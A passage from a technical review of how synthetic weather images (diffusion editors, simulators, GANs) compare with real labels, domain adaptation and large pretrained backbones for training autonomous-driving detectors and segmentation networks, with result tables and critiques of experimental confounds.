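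Most of these models also work on a compressed version of the picture. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, each cell of the compressed version covers 8 × 8 pixels. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high is then about two or three cells wide and six high, so the model can easily distort small figures.

To make the result follow a text, the network estimates the noise twice, with and without the text, and the program exaggerates the difference:

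ε_used = ε_without + s·(ε_with − ε_without)

Suppose a diffusion model's estimate is 0.20 without the words "dense fog" in the prompt and 0.30 with them. A guidance scale s of 1 then gives 0.30, and a scale of 1.9 gives 0.39. A higher scale produces thicker fog but is more likely to change the objects in it.

A text prompt gives little control over where objects appear in an image. Engineers can attach a network called ControlNet to a diffusion model so that it also follows a map of depth, edges or labelled boxes. In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of map matters when turning ACDC images into fog, rain, snow and night. Detailed line drawings of the originals preserved the objects well, and a detector scored 65.2% on the resulting images, compared with 52.5% when the model used a depth map alone. But the drawings also fixed details as fine as the texture of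 tree bark, so CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, recognised the intended weather in only 56% of the frames.

The generator receives different maps for different parts of the picture: line drawings of vehicles, people and signs, a coarser sketch of everything except the sky, and depth for the whole scene. Training also gave extra weight to errors on important objects. CLIP then recognised the weather in 95% of frames, and the detector scored 65.9%.

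### What broad pretraining adds

*FrozenDrive* uses snow to test the benefit of pretraining, since its driving dataset, nuScenes, contains none. Its developers kept Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and trained only a ControlNet and some small networks that process the guidance. When prompted for heavy snow, this system produced snow throughout the scene. When the developers instead added new layers to Stable Diffusion and trained them on nuScenes, the same prompt produced only weak signs of snow, apparently because the extra training had damaged the link between words and pictures.

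The team used CLIP to measure how well images matched descriptions of snowy driving. Ordinary nuScenes images scored 0.195, and real snowy images from another dataset scored 0.271. FrozenDrive's images scored 0.251, which is 73% of the way from the ordinary score to the real snowy one. DriveArena and MagicDrive-V2, two earlier generators that had adapted more of their networks to driving data, got 43% and 30% of the way. However, FrozenDrive's night images scored slightly higher than real ones (0.275 against 0.266), so a good match with the text doesn't show that an image is realistic.

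General pictures also don't show how night looks through a particular camera. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, wanted night images for test sets that lacked them, including one based on BDD100K. They found hand-written instructions to a large image editor too unreliable, so they fine-tuned CycleGAN-Turbo, which builds on a pretrained diffusion model, with unpaired real day and night images from the same dataset. This approach again requires real photographs of the missing condition. They add that training images need not match the real condition as closely as test images, because a mismatch in testing biases the result.

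### Instruct Pix2Pix and the discarded images

Training images with less exact weather may still help a detector. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues tested this in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), using a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions to alter clear daytime images from BDD100K. For rain, they first asked the model what the picture would look like in heavy rain, then told it to add drops on the lens. They kept the guidance scale between 1.25 and 2 to reduce hallucinations, which are unrequested changes such as a missing car.

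They still had to check the results by hand. Of the 4,247 images they edited for each condition, they discarded 30% of the foggy ones, 19% of the rainy ones, 11% of the snowy ones and 3% of the night ones. The procedure removes whole images and repairs none, although some captions in the paper describe the hallucinations as "corrected". Fog may have the highest rate partly because a person can't easily tell an erased car from one that the fog would hide. Discarding images may also leave fewer crowded scenes, since the editing is more likely to erase someone from an image with twenty pedestrians.

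The team trained three detectors on about 7,000 clear images, then trained new copies on a mixed set of the same size, half clear and half generated. They tested both versions of each detector on 250 real ACDC images for each adverse condition and 250 clear BDD100K images. The scores are mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Real test images | Faster R-CNN, clear set | Faster R-CNN, mixed set | YOLOv10 medium, clear set | YOLOv10 medium, mixed set | YOLOv10 nano, clear set | YOLOv10 nano, mixed set |
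|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 63.5 | 72.8 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 27.1 | 26.0 |
| Fog | 42.9 | 44.9 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Night | 34.5 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| Rain | 34.8 | 37.5 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Snow | 41.3 | 43.5 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 19.1 |

Faster R-CNN improved in every condition. Among the adverse conditions, only the night gain is large compared with the one- or two-point variation between random resamples of the test images. The largest gain overall was in clear weather, although the mixed set contained half as many clear images. Learning about weather can't explain that gain, so some of the others may also come from more varied images or from chance in training.

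Neither YOLOv10 detector improved overall. Both also scored poorly in clear weather, which suggests a problem with their training. Gurbindo and colleagues say this needs more investigation.

The same method gave much better results in the CARLA simulator, where all three detectors improved in fog, rain and darkness. The smallest rose from 30.2% to 39.1% in fog. CARLA rendered the test weather, so the detectors could not have improved by learning quirks of Instruct Pix2Pix's images. But the training and test images came from the same simulated world, while the experiment on real images used American streets for training and mostly Swiss ones for testing.

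### Simulator, diffusion model and GAN

Engineers can replace the damaged parts of a picture instead of discarding it if they have a reliable picture of the same scene, which a simulator can supply. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, recorded clear-weather drives in the CARLA simulator, then replayed the same movements of every car and pedestrian in fog, rain and darkness to get matched pairs of images, which real traffic can't provide.

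A diffusion model called ALDM then drew more realistic versions of the scenes from their pixel labels. It could also make snow, which CARLA lacks. Because ALDM drew some objects badly, especially cyclists, the team blended its pictures with the simulator's:

blend = w·(diffusion image) + (1 − w)·(simulator image)

The blend gave ALDM's image a weight w and the simulator's image the remaining 1 − w. The weight w was 0.9 for buildings and sky, 0.8 for road, 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 0.1 for cars and traffic lights. If a traffic light has a brightness of 0.8 in the simulator and ALDM darkens it to 0.3, its brightness in the blend is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75, so it is still visible.

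In another version, the team used ControlNet, which tended to erase small objects and distort details such as tail lights. They divided each ControlNet picture into 512 cells, measured how much the content of each cell had changed, and gave the simulator's picture more weight where the change was large.

Finally, a GAN trained on the matched pairs, and a tenth of its clear training images were real. It then added fog, rain, snow or darkness to real clear images from ACDC, which already had labels.

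The blending stage adjusted the colours of each blended picture to match one of 20 unlabelled ACDC frames of the same condition. The method therefore used some real images of bad weather, although the team describes it as needing no data from the target conditions. The adjustment transfers only the average and spread of the colours, so it could not have taught the GAN what snowflakes or reflections look like. The diffusion models had probably also trained on pictures of bad weather before the project began.

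Trained on ACDC's clear images and the synthetic ones, the segmentation network Rein, which uses a large pretrained backbone, reached an mIoU of 78.57% on ACDC's adverse test images. Its published score without the synthetic images is 77.6%. That version probably had not trained on ACDC's clear images either, so the synthetic images can't take credit for the whole difference. Shapiro and colleagues give no test score for Rein trained on the clear ACDC images alone, but they do give one for ACDC's validation images. These are averages over ten training runs, as mIoU in percent:

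| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ACDC | 83.5 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Clear ACDC and filtered copies | 83.3 | 60.6 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Clear ACDC and the final synthetic mix | 83.4 | 60.5 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Clear and adverse ACDC | 85.5 | 62.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The final mix raised the overall score by 1.4 points, but in bad weather it did no better than simple image filters. Averaged over the four adverse conditions, the network trained with filtered copies scored 75.3%, and the one trained with the final mix scored 75.2%. Since the mix included the filtered copies, the more elaborate images brought no visible benefit in the conditions they were meant for, and their advantage came from clear weather.

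The final mix combined the filtered copies, simulator scenes restyled with ControlNet, and output from a GAN trained on simulator pairs without any diffusion. The result therefore also doesn't measure the full chain of simulator, diffusion model and GAN.

The team had chosen these components after tests with an object detector. In adverse conditions, the detector scored 33.9% with that GAN's images, 33.3% with filtered copies, and 32.8% or 32.5% with the full chain, depending on the diffusion model. When they left out the GAN and trained the detector directly on simulated scenes, adding ALDM's images cut its overall score from 29.9% to 20.6%. They don't report the detector's score after training on clear ACDC images alone, so the results can be used to compare the methods with each other but not to show that any of them helped.

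### Steady weather across frames and cameras

Many driving systems use several cameras and compare successive frames, so editing each picture separately can create false signals. A puddle might appear in one frame and vanish in the next, or a lorry might change colour between two cameras. Such flicker may have caused some of the erratic steering in DeepRoad.

*FrozenDrive* handles both problems in its attention layers, where each patch of the picture takes a weighted average of information from other patches, with larger weights for closer matches. It joins the patches from all six nuScenes cameras into one list, so a patch showing the back of a lorry at the edge of one view can use information from the front of the lorry in the next view. Each patch can also use information from the previous frame. These changes affect only the input to the layers, so Stable Diffusion's parameters stay unchanged.

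Removing the link to the previous frame worsened FrozenDrive's Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of the FID, from 144 to 174. FrozenDrive still trails several generators that started from video models. Hu and colleagues started from the text-to-video model CogVideoX. Their system stitches the six views into one large picture and edits them together in clips of 45 frames. Each clip starts from the last frame of the previous clip, and in their example a white van keeps its appearance for more than 250 frames.

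FrozenDrive generates a new scene from a road map, labelled boxes, depth, camera positions and a text description, rather than editing a photograph. The boxes provide the labels, which are correct only if the generator draws a recognisable object in each box. To check this, the team recreated nuScenes validation scenes in their original conditions and tested UniAD, a driving network trained on real images, on both versions. Its detection score was 38.0% on the real images and 21.9% on the generated ones. For bicycles, it fell from 36.1% to 9.2%.

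Because bicycles are rare, FrozenDrive's training counts an error on a bicycle about three times as much as one on the background. An error on a car counts only 5% more than one on the background. Without these weights, the bicycle score was even lower, at 1.9%.

Editing the original video, as AutoAWG does, preserves more. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues, a different detector scored 35.5% on real images, 33.8% on AutoAWG's versions and 18.2% on MagicDrive-V2's.

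FrozenDrive's images were still useful for training. The team trained SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, maps the road and plans a route, on dry daytime scenes from nuScenes. They then continued its training with some scenes replaced by generated night or rain versions, and tested it on 12 real scenes for each condition. Detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), in percent. The planning error is the distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's position, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead.

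| Added training images | Night, detection | Night, planning error | Rain, detection | Rain, planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 1.40 | 31.6 | 0.75 |
| Hand-built filters | 7.4 | 1.24 | 30.8 | 0.76 |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 1.09 | 33.5 | 0.71 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 1.11 | 33.9 | 0.73 |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 0.93 | 35.2 | 0.58 |

At night, the detection score nearly tripled, and the score for mapping the road rose from 6.0% to 21.0%. The gains in rain were smaller, at 3.6 points for detection and 6.6 for mapping. Filters helped much less at night than in the Bosch study, perhaps because SparseDrive performed much worse to begin with.

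The version without added images seems to have had 20 fewer rounds of training in detection and mapping, which may exaggerate the gains from adding them. The comparison between generators is fairer because the versions with added images all followed the same schedule. However, each condition has only 12 scenes of 20 seconds, or four minutes of driving. The planning error measures how far the planned route was from one driver's choice, so it can't show whether the planned route was safe.

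The generator had already trained on night and rain scenes in nuScenes, so the night and rain results do not show what pretraining can do without real examples. The training set contains 2,863 labelled night samples and 5,060 labelled rain samples. The team could have trained SparseDrive directly on these samples but reports no such comparison. Snow would have been a test of an unseen condition, but nuScenes has no snowy scenes.

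### Three weather editors from 2026

AutoAWG is one of three recent systems that change the weather in an existing driving video. Of the other two, *AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about light and surfaces, while *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns the weather from thousands of real videos.

| | AutoWeather4D | AutoAWG | RealWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
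| Guidance for the generator | Rendered weather, based on estimated depth and materials | Depth, sketches and object outlines | The original video and a text |
| Real adverse training data | None beyond the pretraining of its components | ACDC images, and night and rain videos from nuScenes | 7,000 videos |
| Driving model trained on the output | HRDA, for segmentation | BEVFusion, for 3D detection | None in the main paper |
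| Gain on real data | 0.6 points mIoU on ACDC, 0.2 on Dark Zurich | 2.0 points mAP on all nuScenes validation scenes | Not measured |

AutoWeather4D first estimates how far away each surface is, which way it faces and what it is made of. A program then lays snow on surfaces that face upwards, adds puddles with ripples, and treats headlights and street lamps as spotlights, so their light can spread through fog or reflect off a wet road. Earlier rendering programs left most of this out. Finally, a diffusion model adds some noise to the rendered video and removes it, using the rendered edges as a guide, to make the video look like camera footage.

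Liu and colleagues fine-tuned HRDA on 6,480 frames from edited Waymo videos. Its mIoU rose from about 49.2% to 49.8% on ACDC and from 23.9% to 24.1% on Dark Zurich, a set of Swiss night images. Liu and colleagues call the gains marginal, attribute their small size to the "inherent saturation" of a highly optimised network, and say they ran the test only to check that the editing preserved the scene. But both scores leave plenty of room for improvement. Shapiro and colleagues list ACDC test scores of 56% to 65% for HRDA and a predecessor after training with unlabelled real images from ACDC. It is also unclear whether the comparison network was fine-tuned on the original Waymo frames, so even the small gain may come from training on new streets rather than from the editing.

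Training AutoAWG required video, but ACDC contains only single labelled images. Hu and colleagues turned each image into a clip by cropping it more and more tightly around the point where the road meets the horizon. The result looks roughly like driving forward, but the zoom enlarges everything at the same rate, so snowflakes grow with the buildings behind them instead of falling.

The team added generated sunny, rainy and night images to the nuScenes training set and trained a camera-only version of BEVFusion. Its mAP on the full validation set rose from 35.5% to 37.5%. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from rainy or night scenes, and the original training set already contained both. The experiment shows that generated variety can help a detector that already has real examples, but it didn't test fog or snow.

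RealWeather trains on real bad-weather videos that have no matching clear versions, so the method generates the clear versions. An image editor changes the first frame of a snowy video to clear weather, and a world model extends the change to the other frames. RealWeather then learns to turn this artificial clear video back into the original, so it learns what snow looks like from real footage.

The artificial clear videos lack effects such as sun glare, and the first version of the model sometimes turned glare into strange precipitation. To fix this, the team used that version to add bad weather to real clear videos, then trained the model to recover the originals. The retrained model removed weather more convincingly, so the team used it to make better clear versions of the real bad-weather videos and trained on those too.

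A further stage of training rewards RealWeather for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. A segmentation network called SAM3 outlines these before and after translation, and the reward rises with the overlap between the outlines. Real fog should hide some objects, which would lower the reward unfairly, so the team calculates it while the model reproduces the video without a weather instruction. The average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69. SAM3 provided both the reward and the final measurement, so another segmentation network would give a fairer test. An overlap of 0.69 still leaves considerable differences between the outlines, though some of these may be SAM3's mistakes.

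Ning and colleagues report that their system got the best realism score of those they compared, including AutoAWG, but the score came from a vision-language model. Earlier results with GANs and synthetic fog give little reason to expect that more realistic images will train better detectors.

### World models from industry

A driving world model is a video generator that learns to predict how street scenes develop, often from earlier frames and the car's planned movements. RealWeather builds on one such model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5. A related model, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, changes the look of a video, guided by text and maps of features such as depth and edges.

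Liu and colleagues measured what Cosmos-Transfer2.5 adds as a source of training images by giving HRDA videos edited by that model instead of AutoWeather4D's. On Dark Zurich, mIoU went from 23.92% to 23.93%. Mean accuracy, the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes, rose from 38.3% to 39.5% on Dark Zurich and from 60.7% to 62.3% on ACDC. The network thus found more of the pixels in some classes, but on Dark Zurich new errors canceled the benefit in mIoU.

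The team blames damage to the scene's structure, but their own check offers little support for this. Vehicle positions matched the originals almost equally well in Cosmos's videos (0.913) and AutoWeather4D's (0.915). The damage may be in parts the check does not cover, such as the road or distant objects. The team also develops a competing system and ran Cosmos with standard text instructions, so NVIDIA's engineers might get better results from it.

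The measured gains from car and technology companies come from research teams testing on public data, including Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi and Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch. In its account of its winter driving, Waymo mentions simulated snowfall but doesn't say how much it improved perception on real roads.

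## How synthetic data compares with real images, adaptation and large pretrained models

Instead of using synthetic images, a team can label real bad-weather images, train on unlabelled ones, start from a larger pretrained network or add another sensor. Few studies of synthetic images test these alternatives, but ACDC's fog images allow a rough comparison for one network, RefineNet. After training on clear-weather images, it scored 46.4% mIoU on fog. Synthetic fog alone did not improve that score, and adding unlabelled real fog images to the synthetic ones raised it to 51.2%. Training with 400 labelled images of real fog raised it to 63.6%.

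### Labelled bad-weather images

Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv2 on 100, 200 or all 1,600 of ACDC's training images to measure how the benefit grows with the number of labels. They tested each version on 2,000 images from other places. The labelling times below are based on ACDC's average of 3.3 hours per image, and the scores are percentages.

| Labelled ACDC images | Labelling time | All 19 classes (mIoU) | Sky | Pavement | Person | Rider |
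|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cityscapes only) | – | 38.0 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| 100 | 330 hours | 47.1 | 87.7 | 54.8 | 42.5 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 660 hours | 49.3 | 90.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 19.1 |
| 1,600 | 5,280 hours | 55.3 | 92.5 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 26.5 |

The first 100 labelled images raised the score by 9.1 points and the next 100 by 2.2. The last 1,400 added 6.0 points, or about 0.4 per hundred. More than half of the first gain came from sky, pavement and buildings, while the scores for people and riders fell. The networks with ACDC labels appear to have trained on ACDC alone, and 100 images contain few riders. Keeping the labelled Cityscapes images in the training set might have prevented that loss. Still, a small labelled set may not improve results for cyclists, even if it raises the average.

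The same labels helped the better network more. All 1,600 raised DeepLabv2's score by 17 points and HRNet's by 40, from 35.3% to 75.0%.

### Labels from a different condition

ACDC's training and test images come from the same country and the same model of camera, so part of these gains may have nothing to do with weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time, with 400 images each, and tested it on all four. These are the scores, as mIoU in percent:

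| Training images | Fog test | Night test | Rain test | Snow test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on fog raised the night score from 25.0% to 40.7%, almost half of the gain from training on night images, although all the fog images were taken in daytime. The network may have learned to rely less on sharp textures, or it may have adapted to the camera and to Swiss streets. Some evidence supports the second explanation. DMAda and GCMA, two methods that adapted a network with night images, scored 50.7% and 52.4% in ACDC's fog, about the same as CMAda, which had used real fog and scored 51.2%.

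This makes many gains from synthetic weather hard to interpret. If training on real daytime fog can improve results at night by 16 points, an improvement on real rain doesn't prove that a network learned anything about rain. The comparison needs to include the same network trained on clear images from the same camera and region.

Labelled images of rain may also help when foggy images are scarce. In the table, training on labelled rain raised the fog score to 65.2%, achieving 85% of the gain from labelled fog, and rain is much easier to find. Synthetic fog gave no gain on the same test images, though with a different network.

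Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that what a network learns at night carries over to other conditions better than the reverse, because the night-trained network scored higher in other conditions than the other networks did at night. But night is also the hardest condition to learn, since the night-trained network scored 59.2% at night, while the networks trained on fog, rain and snow scored at least 68.7% in their own conditions. The result reverses for night and rain when transfer is measured as a share of the possible gain. Rain images brought 61% of the gain that night images brought at night, while night images brought 24% of the gain that rain images brought in rain.

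Training one network on all four conditions works at least as well as training a separate network for each. HRNet scored 75.0% with one network and 70.9% with separate networks. For DeepLabv3+ the difference was only 0.4 points.

### Real images of sun glare

Some conditions last only seconds, so collecting images of them takes a lot of recording, even in a sunny place. For *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) recorded about 40 hours of dashcam video around Orlando, Florida, to find traffic signs in sun glare. Only 18 minutes, or 0.75% of the footage, went into the dataset. The team labelled signs on every fifth frame, with at most 30 frames of any one sign per clip, which gave 2,157 images from 33 videos.

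Several detectors trained on LISA, an American traffic-sign dataset without strong glare, had an average mAP of 19.4% on these glare images. Training on real glare images instead roughly doubled the average to 39.6%, and training on a mixture of both raised it to 42.3%.

As with ACDC, the glare images used for training came from the same cameras and roads as the test images, so the gain can't be credited to glare alone. Many frames also show the same sign a fraction of a second apart. A fair test would keep each video entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

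The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that glare in the GLARE dataset is mostly in the sky and seldom directly on the signs. Each image also has only one labelled sign, even when several are visible, and which sign is labelled varies between neighbouring frames. Correct detections of unlabelled signs therefore count as false alarms, which lowers all the scores. The dataset is better evidence that real examples help with signs near a low sun than with signs hidden by its glare.

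### How a network learns from unlabelled images

Labelling bad-weather images takes far more work than collecting them, and domain adaptation lets a network train on them without labels. Most recent methods use self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions. The network first trains on labelled clear-weather images. A copy of it, called the teacher, then predicts a label for every pixel of the unlabelled bad-weather images. The original network, called the student, trains on these predictions together with the labelled clear-weather images.

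The student gets a harder version of each picture, for example with parts covered up, because a network that just copied its own answers would learn nothing. The teacher might recognise a wet pavement from the kerb beside it. If the student's version hides the kerb, the student has to use other signs, such as the pavement's position beside a row of buildings.

The teacher changes slowly to keep its labels steady. After every training step, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, set each of the teacher's parameters to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's value. If the student stopped changing, the teacher would close 63% of the gap between them in 1,000 steps. They also give less weight to images on which the teacher is less confident. If its confidence is above a chosen threshold on 60% of an image's pixels, the errors on that image's predicted labels get a weight of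 0.6.

Self-training can't easily correct errors that the teacher model makes with high confidence. If the teacher labels a snow-covered pavement as road with high confidence, the student model learns the same error, and updating the teacher from the student then reinforces it.

### Adaptation on ACDC, from 2021 to 2026

Early results from adaptation were poor. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight adaptation methods on DeepLabv2, using labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. Six scored below the 38.0% reached by a network trained only on Cityscapes. The best, FDA, reached 45.7%, less than the 47.1% from 100 labelled images. Most of the methods had worked well on the standard test at the time, which was adapting from video-game scenes to clear-weather photographs.

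FDA gives clear pictures the broad colour and brightness patterns of the unlabelled ones, then trains on the altered pictures with their original labels. The most successful adaptation method in that test was therefore a simple way of making synthetic images. It was the only one of the eight methods that improved results in snow when the team adapted to each condition separately.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Li and colleagues list 55.4% for DAFormer, 68.0% for HRDA and 70.4% for MIC, three methods published in 2022 and 2023, and reached 75.7% themselves. None of these used labels from ACDC. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 47.1% from 100 labels, because the networks have improved too. In *BTSeg*, Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert (2023) measured 50.7% on the same test for SegFormer trained only on half-size Cityscapes images. MIC uses a similar encoder, so adaptation and larger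 images together account for about 20 points of its score.

Li and colleagues added a step for large surfaces that bad weather makes hard to tell apart, such as a foggy sky and a pale building. Their program divides the image into 64 patches and measures the teacher model's uncertainty in each, as one minus the difference between its two highest class probabilities. A patch with 0.5 for sky and 0.4 for building has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.03 has an uncertainty of 0.08. The program then copies sky pixels from a patch with low uncertainty over those in a patch with high uncertainty. The student model should still label the area as sky, because only its appearance has changed.

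In a smaller version of the system, this raised the score on ACDC's validation images from 62.6% to 64.5%, averaged over three runs that typically varied by about 0.7 points. Mixing pixels between different classes lowered it to 60.5%. In the full system, the method added between 1.3 and 2.0 points. The remaining 3 or more points of improvement over MIC came with a newer pretrained backbone, DINOv3. Li and colleagues suspect that the method works less well on very dark nights, when sky and trees are hard to tell apart.

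Künzel and colleagues used ACDC's pairs of bad-weather and clear images to train an encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into internal signals) to produce similar signals for both images of the same place. Their method ignores cars and people, since these differ between the two drives. It needs no hand-made labels for the bad-weather images, but someone has to drive every route twice, and only 1,312 of the 1,600 pairs matched well enough to use.

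### Synthetic rain against unlabelled real rain

In *DA-RAW*, Jeon, Seo and Min (2023) compared synthetic weather with adaptation. They trained Faster R-CNN on labelled Cityscapes images, then tried to improve it with either physics-based synthetic rain or unlabelled real images. The table gives mAP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Remedy | Synthetic rain | Real rain (BDD100K) | Real snow (BDD100K) |
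|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| Physics-based synthetic rain | 41.8 | 22.1 | 18.1 |
| SWDA, an earlier adaptation method | 36.7 | 31.1 | 28.4 |
| DA-RAW, the team's adaptation method | 35.6 | 34.5 | 30.3 |

Training on synthetic rain raised detection scores by 10 points on images from the same program but lowered them by more than 9 points in real rain. DA-RAW, which adapts the detector in two ways, gained 2.9 points in real rain. The first part trains a classifier to tell clear images from rainy ones using the detector's internal signals, while the detector learns to produce signals that the classifier can't tell apart. The second part groups the signals for each class around a few typical examples, so that a car behind a raindrop produces nearly the same signals as a car in plain view. On its own, the second part added 2.1 points, compared with 0.8 for the first.

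The large loss Jeon and colleagues found from synthetic rain conflicts with Tremblay and colleagues' result, where the same kind of program gained about 3 points in real rain. Tremblay and colleagues took all their images from one dataset, while Jeon and colleagues changed both the continent and the camera. Tremblay and colleagues also increased the rain in stages, which might have avoided some of the loss in the other study. Jeon and colleagues had little reason to look for the best schedule, since synthetic rain was the rival method. Their result is therefore weak evidence that synthetic rain must do harm, but it supports trying a few thousand unlabelled photographs first.

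### A few new parameters on a frozen backbone

A pretrained backbone draws on images collected before the driving project began. DINOv2, for example, learned from 142 million unlabeled images. If only one in a thousand showed fog, snow or darkness, that would be 142,000 images, about 35 times as many as ACDC contains.

It is difficult to train the backbone on road images without degrading what it learned in pretraining. Cityscapes has only 2,975 labelled training images, while the large version of DINOv2 has 304 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so ordinary training can fit the model too closely to the streets in those images. Rein leaves all 304 million parameters unchanged and trains about 3 million new ones, along with the final part of the network, which assigns the classes. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version.

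The backbone divides an image into patches and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, Rein adds a correction to the features of each patch, f, before passing them on:

f′ = f + Δf

To calculate Δf, Rein compares the patch with 100 learned lists of numbers, called tokens:

S = softmax(f·Tᵀ / √c)

T holds the tokens, and c is the length of each list. S gives the patch's similarity to each token as shares that add up to 1. A patch showing a wheel might have a share of 0.6 for one token and small shares for the rest. Rein mixes the tokens in these proportions, and a small network turns the mixture and the original features into the correction. Rein leaves the first token out of the mixture, so a patch that matches this token takes little from the others and keeps more of its original features.

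Rein saves parameters by multiplying two smaller tables to produce each layer's tokens. For 100 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, a full table would have 102,400 parameters, while two tables of 100 by 16 and 16 by 1,024 have 17,984 in total.

Wei and colleagues trained several backbones on Cityscapes in three ways, then tested them on ACDC's validation images. The scores are mIoU in percent.

| Backbone | Whole backbone trained | Backbone frozen | Frozen, with Rein |
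|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 63.2 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| EVA02, large | 69.4 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| DINOv2, large | 68.9 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| DINOv2, giant | 69.0 | 71.3 | 72.5 |

With the large DINOv2 model, freezing the backbone gave almost all of the benefit, and Rein added only 0.4 points. Rein added more than 7 points to CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions, but the result was still well below that of DINOv2 without Rein. In these results, the choice of pretrained model matters more than the tuning method.

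### How much room the best models leave

On ACDC's test images, Rein scored 77.6% without any bad-weather training images from a driving dataset, compared with 75.0% for HRNet trained with all 1,600 ACDC labels. Wei and colleagues then added self-training on the unlabelled ACDC images and reached 78.4% with the giant version of DINOv2. A year later, Li and colleagues described a lower score, 75.7%, as a new record. Shapiro and colleagues added synthetic images and clear ACDC images to Rein's training data and reached 78.57%. The scores with unlabelled real images and with synthetic images were each about one point above 77.6%, but neither comparison isolates the cause of the gain.

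Real labels don't add much to such a network either. In Shapiro and colleagues' validation runs, which all included clear ACDC images, adding the labelled bad-weather images raised the average over the four conditions by almost four points, while adding synthetic images raised it by about one. The gain from real labels is a better estimate of the remaining room for improvement than the distance to 100%, because ACDC's labels include regions that nobody could identify from the degraded image alone.

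Some conditions and classes score below the average. Rein scored 70.6% at night and between 76% and 80% in the other conditions. Li and colleagues' network scored 92.3% on cars but 60.4% on riders. More images of cyclists in bad weather might help, but the diffusion models in earlier experiments drew cyclists worst.

Rein also handles heavy image noise poorly. On Cityscapes images with the strongest artificial Gaussian noise, its score fell to 6.2%, while HGFormer, an older network that scored 10 points lower than Rein on ACDC, scored 27.2%. Adding noise to the training images takes almost no effort. However, Rein did much better on real night images, which suggests that the artificial noise was unusually severe.

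Pretrained backbones may also make synthetic scenes more useful. Wei and colleagues used Rein to train the giant DINOv2 on labelled scenes from one video game, and it scored 71.9% on real, clear Cityscapes images. Adding two more synthetic datasets raised this to 79.0%, still without any labelled street photographs. But the extra scenes added only 1.4 points on BDD100K, perhaps because they look more like Cityscapes than like BDD100K.

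These results are for segmentation with very large networks. Detection seems to have more room for improvement, since the large pretrained detector that Gohari and colleagues tested reached an mAP of only 56% in adverse conditions. A car may also need a smaller, faster network, which could gain more from extra images. But the large network could label real bad-weather recordings to train the smaller one, so generated images would also have to give better results than those recordings.

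### Retrieving real images instead of generating them

A text-to-image model learns from real pictures, so another option is to search its training set for suitable ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared this with generation in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They fine-tuned a CLIP image classifier either on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion or on real ones from LAION-2B, the collection of captioned web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. They selected the real pictures by searching captions for class names or by using CLIP to match pictures with text.

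The largest difference was in recognising types of aircraft. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. On all five tasks, retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to blur and other artefacts in the generated images, and partly to wrong details in them.

Geng and colleagues argue that a generator can't add information about the world that its training images lacked. To apply this to driving, a team must be able to search the generator's training set, find enough relevant images and get labels for them. A caption such as "Boeing 747 at Heathrow" already contains the label needed for classification, but one such as "snowy street in Oslo" doesn't locate the pedestrians. A clear-weather photograph keeps its bounding boxes when it is edited to add snow, so synthetic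 images have an advantage in driving that they lacked in Geng and colleagues' tests.

A team could still retrieve images of snowy streets and use them for self-training, which needs no labels. None of the studies covered here compares this with using a diffusion model's edits. Li and colleagues' list of results gives a hint of how the two might compare. W-ControlUDA, which combines diffusion-made images with unlabelled ACDC images, scored 72.8%, while WA2Net, which adapts without a diffusion model, scored 73.8%.

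The argument is much stronger for generators trained on labelled driving data, such as SUSTechGAN and FrozenDrive, because a detector could have trained directly on the same images.

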